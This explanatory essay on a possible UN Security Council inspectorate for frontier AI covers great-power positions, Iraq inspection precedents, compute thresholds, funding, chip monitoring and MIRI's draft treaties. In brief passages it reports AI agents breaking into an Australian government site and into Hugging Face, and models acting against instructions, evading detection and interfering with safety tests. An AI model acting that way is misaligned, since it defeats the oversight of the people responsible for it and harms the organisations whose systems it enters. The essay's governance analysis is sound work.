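The American position is hard to reconcile with a UN inspectorate. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the Council's meeting on 23 September 2026 that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he also rejected a "global regulator" and told other governments to regulate for their own people, as the United States would for Americans.

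In February the United States had objected even to the UN's Scientific Panel, which has no power over anyone. Its delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence", according to AP (2026), and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The Assembly still approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting no.

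China sounds much more welcoming. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the September meeting that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that states should soon agree on a global framework with broad support, Xinhua reported. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

But Fu has also shown where Chinese support might stop. On 24 November he told the Council that China opposes using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was probably thinking of American pressure on China, but a government that wanted to keep foreign inspectors out of its data centres could use the same argument. China has not had to say whether it would let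 inspectors in, because it can rely on the United States to refuse first.

Russia wants each state to decide its own controls. Its delegate said in September, according to Xinhua, that any international talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus, which would give every participant something like a veto.

| Permanent member | Position at the Council, September 2026 | Russian draft supporting the UN's AI bodies, November 2026 | Two Assembly texts on military AI, December 2025 |
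|---|---|---|---|
| China | A global framework, with the UN as the main channel | In favour | Against neither |
| France | Common rules and a global governance mechanism under the UN | Objected, through the EU | Against the text on nuclear command |
| Russia | National controls, with talks by consensus | Sponsor | Against both |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent | Objected | Against the text on nuclear command |
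| United States | No global regulator; countries should share best practices | Objected | Against both |

Two General Assembly votes in December 2025 suggest that the permanent members become more cautious when their own weapons are involved. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that one text, which demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, passed by 118 votes to 9. France and Britain voted against it, though both favour public control of frontier AI. The other text did little more than arrange informal talks in Geneva, and it passed by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia against.

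Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian draft that divided the Second Committee in November 2026, and Brazil and India voted for it, according to 72news.ru. EconoTimes gives some of the reasons for the split. The United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the sponsors were trying to influence another UN process before talks on it had properly begun. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no assured funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

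Many of the governments that approved the panel's members in February could not agree on a text supporting its work when Russia proposed one nine months later. Advocates of an inspectorate would need to think carefully about who introduces the resolution.

The prospects in the Council are worse. The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees too little consensus there for a new body on AI, so it recommends that the Council adapt what it already has, for example by holding regular briefings on AI and asking existing expert groups to look for violations involving AI. It expects the permanent members to resist even some of those changes, particularly on military AI. The centre's judgement that consensus is lacking covers any new body, however limited its powers, so it applies even more strongly to one that could enter data centres. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported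 that the September meeting ended with no international agreement.

The United States and China have made some progress without the UN. Donald Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington the day after the Council met, and their governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a "narrow" deal. The deal gives outsiders no right to check anything. It could lead to mutual verification, as Cold War talks eventually did, or both governments could conclude from it that they can manage without a UN body.

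### Who could press them to cooperate?

Iraq usually admitted inspectors when the embargo or the threat of air strikes made refusing look worse than complying. The Council could not credibly threaten the United States or China with either. Both governments also think of AI as a contest. Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, will come out on top. Fu accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". A government that believes it is in such a race has reason to see any inspection as a delay, and perhaps as an advantage for its rival.

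Other countries could still apply some pressure as customers. The governments that signed the September Call could refuse to buy models that no independent inspector had examined. They would have to be willing to do without the best models while the developers decided whether to allow inspection, and to accept that the American government would probably call the policy a trade barrier.

Countries that have suffered an AI incident have the strongest motive to support an inspection body. On the day of the Council's meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website holding health statistics in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

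The developers may be easier to persuade than Iraq was. Altman told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can monitor it and keep it safe, Xinhua reported. Amodei wanted verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. Iraq's government owned the weapons factories and was obstructing the inspectors. A private company in the United States could let UN testers query its models remotely even if the government disliked the idea, as long as the government did not forbid it.

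That would be an advantage, though nobody has tested it. A company may support verification in general but object to a report that stops a product launch. The Council also did not hear from any Chinese developer in September, so it has little idea whether one would cooperate on the same terms.

### What inspectors would be looking for

Chemical weapons inspectors can test a sample for sarin, which has no civilian use. AI inspectors would find racks of chips that could be training a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues put it, AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while earlier inspectors often had to establish only whether a substance was present.

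Inspectors in Iraq spent years on equipment with both civilian and military uses, as AI inspectors would, but they could usually tie it to something unambiguous, such as a shell full of mustard agent. An AI inspectorate would seldom have evidence this clear to show the Security Council. If it reported that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the developer could reply that the testers had turned off the model's safeguards, or that the amateur could have found the same information in a library. Russia attacked the methods of the Syria investigators even when the evidence was sarin, and a finding about a model's capability would be much easier to attack.

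Definitions would also go out of date quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures, written for its start in 1997, still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures.

The EU's AI Act shows how this happens. Under the act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training runs become 16 times larger in two years. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold tenfold, which would offset about 20 months of growth.

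An outdated threshold catches more models that are no longer exceptional, which wastes inspectors' time. Developers can also build something powerful while staying below it, for example by training a small model on a large one's answers or by splitting the work between data centres in different countries. The EU can amend its threshold by its own procedures, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a change to a Council inspectorate's definition.

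### What could "finished" mean?

UNSCOM could at least count Iraq's weapons, such as its mustard shells, and subtract the ones it had destroyed. An AI inspectorate's list of models to inspect would never get shorter, because a developer whose model passes every test this year will train another next year.

The founders could apply the word to a single inspection, which would end when inspectors had tested a model or matched a training run to its declaration. A developer would get a clear answer, but this would not determine when the inspectorate itself could close.

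A more ambitious criterion for closing an inspectorate would be that researchers had learned to control advanced AI reliably. Wasil argues that international limits on AI should aim to leave time for research into understanding and controlling it, not to delay it permanently. He concedes that nobody knows how long the research would take, and suggests that a joint international laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years, depending on how well the great powers got on. This criterion would be about as vague as Iraq's promise never to acquire banned weapons again, and governments would disagree about whether the researchers had succeeded.

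Inspectors would also struggle to prove that a danger was absent. A test can show that a model can do something harmful, but if the behaviour doesn't appear, the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The model may also interfere with the test. Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Inspectors would face Perricos's "residue of uncertainty" again with every new model.

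The lack of a clear end point may do less harm to AI inspections than it did in Iraq. Every unresolved question about Iraq's weapons prolonged the embargo and gave the Security Council another source of disagreement, whereas an AI developer would not be waiting for sanctions to be lifted. The IAEA and the 1540 Committee have no end point either, and both have lasted for decades. The lack of one would matter most if governments attached penalties to the inspections, such as a ban on new training runs until a developer had answered every question.

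### Money and engineers

Iraqi oil paid for both commissions in Iraq. Neither the United States nor China will hand over export revenue to pay for its own inspection, so an AI inspectorate would need money from governments in general. The UN also has less money than before. United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026* describes a cut of about 15 per cent in resources and the loss of 2,900 posts. United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the committee failed to agree on emergency measures and postponed the question to a later session, although Guterres had warned that the UN could run out of cash by July.

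Salaries would be a large part of the cost. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to the Uppsala figures, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Paying 100 AI inspectors, about as many inspectors as the OPCW has, at the bottom of the industry range would cost $50 million a year. That is roughly five times what UNMOVIC cost a year at the end and 1.4 per cent of the UN's whole budget for 2026.

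Governments could easily afford that. The UN's common pay scale is a more awkward obstacle, because other departments that had just lost staff would not welcome an exception for AI engineers.

Arms control organisations have also faced less competition for staff. Few private companies want to hire a specialist in nerve agents, but AI companies would want to hire AI inspectors. The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. AI inspectors who stayed longer might still fall behind, because the knowledge they bring from a laboratory could be out of date within a couple of years.

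Some people who understand these systems will work for less than an industry salary. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, by agreement with their developers, and a UN inspectorate could borrow staff from institutes like it, as UNSCOM borrowed most of its New York staff from governments. It would then have the same difficulty UNSCOM had in showing that the borrowed experts worked only for the UN, especially to China if most of them were British or American.

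### Protecting secrets

Inspectors could steal an AI model more easily than a missile. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the whole product. The methods used to produce it are also valuable, and an inspector who is an experienced engineer could remember some of them and possibly take them to a better-paid job at a competitor.

Governments would worry about each other's nationals serving as inspectors as much as about theft by companies. UNSCOM's experience would give China good reason to fear American spying through a UN body, and the United States has said openly that it distrusts bodies in which authoritarian states have influence. IAEA safeguards agreements let a state reject individual inspectors, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. But governments can abuse such a right, as Russia and China showed when they turned down every candidate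 for the Iran panel.

Military use makes the problem harder. Guterres told the Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring, Xinhua reported. If armed forces and ordinary customers use versions of the same model, a thorough test of the civilian version could reveal how the military one behaves. A government could therefore plausibly call almost any frontier model a defence secret.

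Remote tests would expose less than a visit, because the inspectors would see only the model's answers. Those answers might be enough to find out whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but they would not show whether the developer had declared all its training runs. Researchers have proposed cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model or the data, but Ansari finds that none is ready for use in a treaty.

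The inspectorate would also need to protect its results. A report that explained exactly how testers got a model to describe a biological weapon would be dangerous in the wrong hands, much like the UNMOVIC files that the Council sealed for 60 years. If the inspectorate withheld those details, governments would have to take its most serious findings on trust.

### What could work in the inspectors' favour

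Shared fear might change some of these calculations. In 2024 Wasil noted that the IAEA's founders had agreed on the danger because they had seen atomic bombs used, while experts still disagreed about whether and how advanced AI might threaten global security. The incidents of 2026 have narrowed that disagreement. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the Assembly's meeting of leaders, compared with five mentions four years earlier. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Neither country can easily treat that kind of accident as the other's problem.

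The early history of nuclear control is a reason not to expect too much from fear alone. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the UN General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose inspections and other safeguards. The United States suggested an international authority whose punishments no state could veto. The Soviet Union refused, and the commission stopped meeting in 1949 and was dissolved by the Assembly in 1952. The IAEA, which had a much more modest role, did not begin work until 1957.

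The American response to this year's incidents also fits that pattern. The United States knew about the Hugging Face break-in when it rejected a global regulator in September and instead accepted a channel to China for incidents. A worse accident, especially one that hurt Americans, could change the government's mind, but it could also persuade the government to lock down its laboratories.

Remote monitoring is a stronger reason for optimism. In the Uppsala database, international organisations used it eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore build an AI inspectorate around continuous monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors mainly when something looked wrong. They would also let unusual readings trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse a great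 power or its ally, which governments have been reluctant to do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Some of the tools an inspection body could use already exist. Ansari rates 20 technical methods for overseeing AI hardware by how close they are to use. Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, because they need the data for billing. Software can recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat.

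These methods are better at finding computers than at showing what the computers are doing. Inspectors cannot tell AI training from climate modelling by power use alone, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often this method would raise a false alarm. The cloud records cover only companies that rent out computing power, not those that train models on their own machines, and the rental companies or their governments would have to hand the records over. If a government refused to let inspectors in, remote monitoring could still give them some information, as satellite images did for UNMOVIC, but they would have to guess about the models themselves.

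The supply of advanced chips might also give inspectors leverage. A handful of companies make these chips, and the most advanced types require machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. The Netherlands signed the September Call. If the governments that control this supply chain made inspection a condition of sale, a country that wanted a large data centre would have to accept inspectors or go without the chips. But the United States controls much of the chain itself, so the condition would bind its customers far more than its own developers.

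Export controls have shown that governments can restrict sales of the chips, but not that they can keep track of the chips. Ansari points out that the American controls on sales to China, which began in October 2022, include no way to verify where a chip goes afterwards or what its owner does with it. Meters built into the chips could help by counting the computation each chip performs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already contains such counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them.

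Ansari cites estimates that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that putting enough of them into use would take another four years. Even if the work began now, inspectors could not rely on them for at least five and a half years. Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then, and China, which has the most to gain from escaping American controls, is working to make its own chips.

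## Which terms in a founding resolution would make the body last?

The most valuable term would keep the inspectorate in existence until the organ that created it votes to end it. Other terms could provide for updating its definitions, paying its staff and preserving their skills if a government shuts them out. All of these terms have drawbacks, mostly for the governments whose votes the founders need.

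### Continuing by default

A Council resolution could copy the clause in resolution 1244 that keeps the Kosovo mission running unless the Council decides otherwise. It should also state that the body keeps working even if a scheduled review never happens or ends without agreement. If resolution 1966 had included that sentence, Russia would have had little basis for claiming that the war crimes Mechanism ceased to exist in July 2026.

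In March 2026, the UN General Assembly adopted *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations*, in which member states agreed to put review clauses in all new mandates and encouraged reviews every three to five years. They agreed to include termination clauses only "as appropriate". They also reaffirmed that a mandate stays valid until it is complete or expires, unless states decide otherwise. That principle would help an AI inspectorate whose review had stalled, although the Assembly cannot tell the Council how to interpret the Council's own resolutions.

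The drawback is that a body can outlast its usefulness, as UNMOVIC did. Permanent members who foresee this may refuse to create the body.

### Deciding when a case is closed

An AI inspectorate has no natural end point, but the resolution could set one for its demands on each developer. It could give inspectors 60 days, the period the Council set for UNMOVIC's list of tasks, to send a developer a list of what it still has to show, and require them to close the case once the developer has shown it. The list should take effect unless the Council rejects it, because if the Council had to approve each list, one permanent member could block it indefinitely.

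A dishonest developer can also learn from a published list where inspectors will not be looking. The inspectors would therefore need a right to reopen a case on new evidence, but that right would make closing a case less valuable to an honest developer.

For the body as a whole, the founders could agree on a procedure instead of a criterion. At each review, the UN's Scientific Panel might advise whether the danger had fallen enough to cut back inspections, before member states voted. Member states would probably not let the experts decide. When diplomats discussed the new mandate reviews, the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, insisted that the process remain "fully member state-led", according to a UN transcript.

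### Definitions that experts can update

The drafters could protect the definition of a frontier model from the veto by putting it in a technical annex that the body's experts can revise. Each revision would stand unless the Council voted to reject it, which would require nine votes and no veto from a permanent member.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand. Two of the researchers it cites wanted governments to meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. Two others thought it might need revising every couple of months, and the Council could hardly negotiate that often.

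The drawback of this flexibility is that experts could widen governments' duties without asking them. The founders might limit this by capping the experts' changes to the threshold at a factor of ten a year and requiring a vote on any new kind of duty.

### Money and staff

If funding is voluntary, a donor can withhold money without a vote to punish inspectors for an unwelcome report. Contributions that the UN requires from all its members are a legal debt, and no country pays more than 22 per cent of the regular budget. But the founders of a Security Council body would need the General Assembly to make a budget decision at about the same time as the Council passed the founding resolution.

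They should also ask the Assembly to let the body build up a reserve, which would require an exception to the rule that the UN credits unspent money to governments. The Assembly now expects anyone proposing a mandate to circulate a note on its likely cost, so funding would come up early anyway.

UNMOVIC made its inspectors UN employees to avoid UNSCOM's problems with borrowed staff. The same rule for an AI inspection body would slow the first inspections, since the UN would have to recruit engineers at salaries far below the industry's. A sensible compromise would allow borrowed experts for the first 18 months but limit how many can come from one country.

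### Surviving a lockout

The resolution should state in advance what inspectors will do if a government shuts them out. After six months without access, for example, the body could reduce the team for that country to a core staff, keep training a roster of inspectors, and continue any monitoring it can do from outside. It would report every six months on who was refusing entry and what it could no longer verify.

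The drafters should also decide who will keep the archives and who will maintain the roster if the body closes. When the Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate, it arranged for the archives to be kept but assigned nobody to maintain the roster.

Governments may resent paying to keep a team in reserve, and AI expertise goes out of date faster than knowledge of nerve agents. The core staff would need regular work testing models elsewhere, or they would be of little use when the country readmitted inspectors.

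### Handing over to a treaty body

A resolution could also be a bridge to a treaty. A note in MIRI's *Article III* points out that the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the job of inspecting the treaty's members. A later AI treaty could likewise give existing inspectors new powers, or transfer them and their files to a new organisation.

The safest rule for handing inspections over to a treaty body would transfer responsibility one country at a time, as each ratifies the treaty, and keep the Council's body for the rest. With a fixed handover date, the inspectors would lose their mandate if the treaty were late. If the handover required named states to ratify, it might never happen, since the same condition has kept the test ban treaty from entering into force. And if the Council's body closed as soon as any treaty entered into force, countries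 outside the treaty would escape inspection.

A treaty body would not necessarily collapse if some members left. *Terminating Treaties* explains that under the Vienna Convention, which sets general rules for treaties, a treaty stays in force as parties leave unless its text requires a minimum number. But countries that leave escape the body's inspections, so the founders might want the Council's mandate to resume automatically for any country that withdraws. A permanent member that wanted to be able to escape inspections by withdrawing would be unlikely to agree.

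### Two draft agreements for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published two detailed drafts of an agreement that would have its own inspectors. Both would go much further than the September Call. They would ban work towards superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every cognitive task) and training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some existing models already exceed.

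MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team set out a second draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This draft replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China, whose inspectors and technical staff would work for a Coalition Technical Body.

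| Term | Superintelligence Agency draft | US–China coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | The United States and China, who may admit others |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review conference every three years | The same |
| Amending the main text | No party may object | The council's members must all agree |
| Changing technical thresholds | Majority of the council | The technical body proposes; either country can veto |
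| Emergency change to a threshold | Lasts 30 days, then needs a majority | Lasts 30 days, then needs both countries |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority of the council | Both countries must agree |
| Regular budget | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's | Only council members pay |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | The same |

The earlier draft's governing council has the same mix of seats as the Security Council but no veto. Eight of its 15 members could send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre over that government's objection. This would protect inspections well, but it is hard to imagine either government signing it.

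Scher and colleagues made the opposite trade-off. They wanted decision-making to reflect that no agreement works without the United States and China, and they thought that fewer decision-makers would allow quicker changes. Under their draft, though, each country can block an inspection of its own suspected sites and can undo an emergency change to a threshold by waiting 30 days and withholding its approval. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run their own verification, using intelligence services and everything the technical body learns. It therefore resembles Cold War arms control more than a UN inspectorate.

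The budget rules would matter in a crisis too. If only two countries funded the body, it might lose about half its income if one stopped paying. The earlier draft spreads the cost among all parties and lets the council cap any one country's share.

Neither draft has an expiry date. MIRI's *Article XV* notes that treaties of unlimited duration can still end, and gives the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations. To make leaving harder, both drafts would require a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the notice period. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for terms this strict. A government that wanted to leave to build more powerful AI would have a strong reason to ignore these terms.

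A Council resolution needs no withdrawal clause, but its drafters could borrow the 30-day emergency change and the technical annexes. They should let an emergency change stand unless the Council rejects it. The two drafts are weaker evidence of what governments would accept. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### Should commitment come before detail?

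Advocates of an AI agreement often argue that governments should commit to the goal first and work out the details afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections but left their details to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. Governments also limited nuclear weapons through a series of treaties over several decades. Exact definitions of frontier AI would soon be out of date, and negotiators who insisted on them might miss the short period after an incident when governments were willing to act. MIRI's *Summary* argues that states often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or near miss suddenly creates it.

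But vague wording may only postpone the argument until the inspectors are at work and governments have more to lose. The Council never agreed on what Iraq had to do to complete its disarmament, which helped to divide its members. People who briefed a working group on mandates in 2025 said that ambiguous drafting also hampers the UN's work more widely, as does a mismatch between tasks and resources (UN, 2025).

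An agreement can stall even when its gaps are clear. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they left the rules for sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits from research on them to an annex. The agreement could not open for signature until members had settled the annex.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more encouraging case. Its drafters could not agree on how long it should last, so they provided for a conference after 25 years at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. As the date approached, some developing countries claimed that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. The American arms control lawyer Thomas Graham disputed this in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, citing the treaty's text and negotiating history. The 1995 conference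 extended the treaty indefinitely.

The drafters left the answer open but specified who would decide, when, and by what majority. UNMOVIC's mandate had no such provisions after 2003. The founders of an AI inspectorate can therefore leave thresholds and test methods until later, provided they name who will set them. They should not postpone deciding whether states must admit inspectors, because governments that object to inspection now would still object later and could cite the ambiguous text.

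### The case for an expiry date

Critics of open-ended mandates can point out that the UN rarely ends one. Its main political bodies and their subsidiaries have passed more than 40,000 resolutions since 1946, and nobody ever revisits most of the mandates in them, according to The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025). Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reports that more than 85 per cent of mandates have no provision for review or termination. Guterres's review of mandates proposed expiry clauses in new resolutions, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates*.

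An expiry date makes governments reconsider a body because it will end if they don't. A promised review is much easier to put off, as the Security Council did with its review of UNMOVIC.

There is also a good argument for limiting the inspectors' power. They would see some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and their findings could delay a product or a military project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse parts of their scheme, such as monitoring training runs and researchers, for authoritarian purposes. If inspectors overstepped their role under an open-ended Council mandate, a single permanent member could keep them in place with its veto. American officials could reasonably fear that China would do this to slow American companies, and Chinese officials could fear the reverse.

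Governments agree more readily to something they can end, so an inspectorate with a three-year term is less likely to be vetoed than an open-ended one. It could at least show whether inspections work.

In a joint submission, ISHR (2026) and other human rights groups asked states to protect human rights mandates from "arbitrary or standardised sunset provisions". Their concern is reasonable, because investigators are most likely to anger a government when they do their job well, and an expiry date gives that government a chance to retaliate.

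An expiry date does fairly little harm in an Assembly resolution, because a majority that values the body can renew it. In the Council, there is a strong argument that an expiry date would make the resolution easier to adopt, but it would also let any permanent member end the body alone by vetoing its renewal. If the permanent members insist on an expiry date, the founders should ask for ten years, the term of the 1540 Committee's current mandate.

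The drafters could also attach the expiry date to the most intrusive power instead of the whole body. The right to enter data centres might lapse after five years unless the Council renewed it, while the staff, the archives and remote monitoring continued. A hostile permanent member could still end the visits by vetoing renewal, but it could not shut down the body that would be needed to resume them.

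### Two resolutions and three shocks

Suppose the Council founds an inspectorate in 2027 with either a vague resolution or a careful one. The vague resolution "invites" states to help verify models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, relies on donations, and calls for a review in due course. The careful one requires states to admit inspectors, puts the same threshold in an annex that experts can change, and includes clauses on continuation and lockouts. In the careful case, the Assembly has also agreed to fund the body from assessed contributions, with a reserve of $25 million. Either body costs $50 million a year, about the salaries of 100 inspectors. Neither resolution has an expiry date, so in law both bodies survive all three shocks.

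**New training methods make the threshold obsolete.** In 2028 a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with 7.2 times less computation. Scher and colleagues cite that figure for the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and say it equals about two years of ordinary progress. A model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations now needs about 4 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold.

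Under the vague resolution, the Council has to amend the text, and the developer's government vetoes the amendment. The inspectors keep checking models trained by older methods but cannot inspect the most capable new ones. Under the careful resolution, the experts lower the threshold to 10²⁵ within days, and the developer's government cannot reverse the change alone. The same staff then has many more models to examine. But if the next advance lets people train dangerous models on ordinary computers, no threshold based on computation will help. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement might not withstand a new approach that needed far fewer chips.

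**The largest contributor stops paying.** In 2029 the United States refuses to fund the inspectorate. Under the vague resolution, if the United States had been giving half the donations, the body loses $25 million a year. It must then dismiss about half its inspectors or find another donor, who may want something in return. Under the careful resolution, the American share is 22 per cent, or $11 million a year, and the reserve covers the gap for a little over two years. After that, other governments have to pay more or accept fewer inspections.

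Legal pressure would not restore the funding. A country loses its General Assembly vote when its arrears reach two years of dues. The American share of the regular budget is about $760 million a year, so if the United States withheld $11 million annually, it would take more than a century to reach that threshold. Even then, it would keep its veto in the Security Council.

**A major state refuses entry.** In 2030 China closes its data centres to the inspectors. Under the vague resolution, China replies that the Council only invited it to cooperate, and Council members argue for months over whether it has broken any rule. The inspectors assigned to China have no instructions for this situation, and some leave for jobs in industry.

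Under the careful resolution, the refusal is clearly a breach, and the inspectors report it to the Council and the Assembly. MIRI's *Article XI* notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention refers its gravest cases to the same two organs. The inspectors keep a core team for China, watch its data centres by satellite, and continue their visits elsewhere. Governments that buy Chinese models know which ones have not been inspected.

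China can still veto any sanctions, so the inspectors would stay outside. American companies would soon object to opening their laboratories while their main competitors keep theirs closed, and the US government might well agree. If it then refused entry too, the inspectors would still have a valid mandate, an up-to-date threshold and most of their budget, but no access to the sites where companies train most frontier models.
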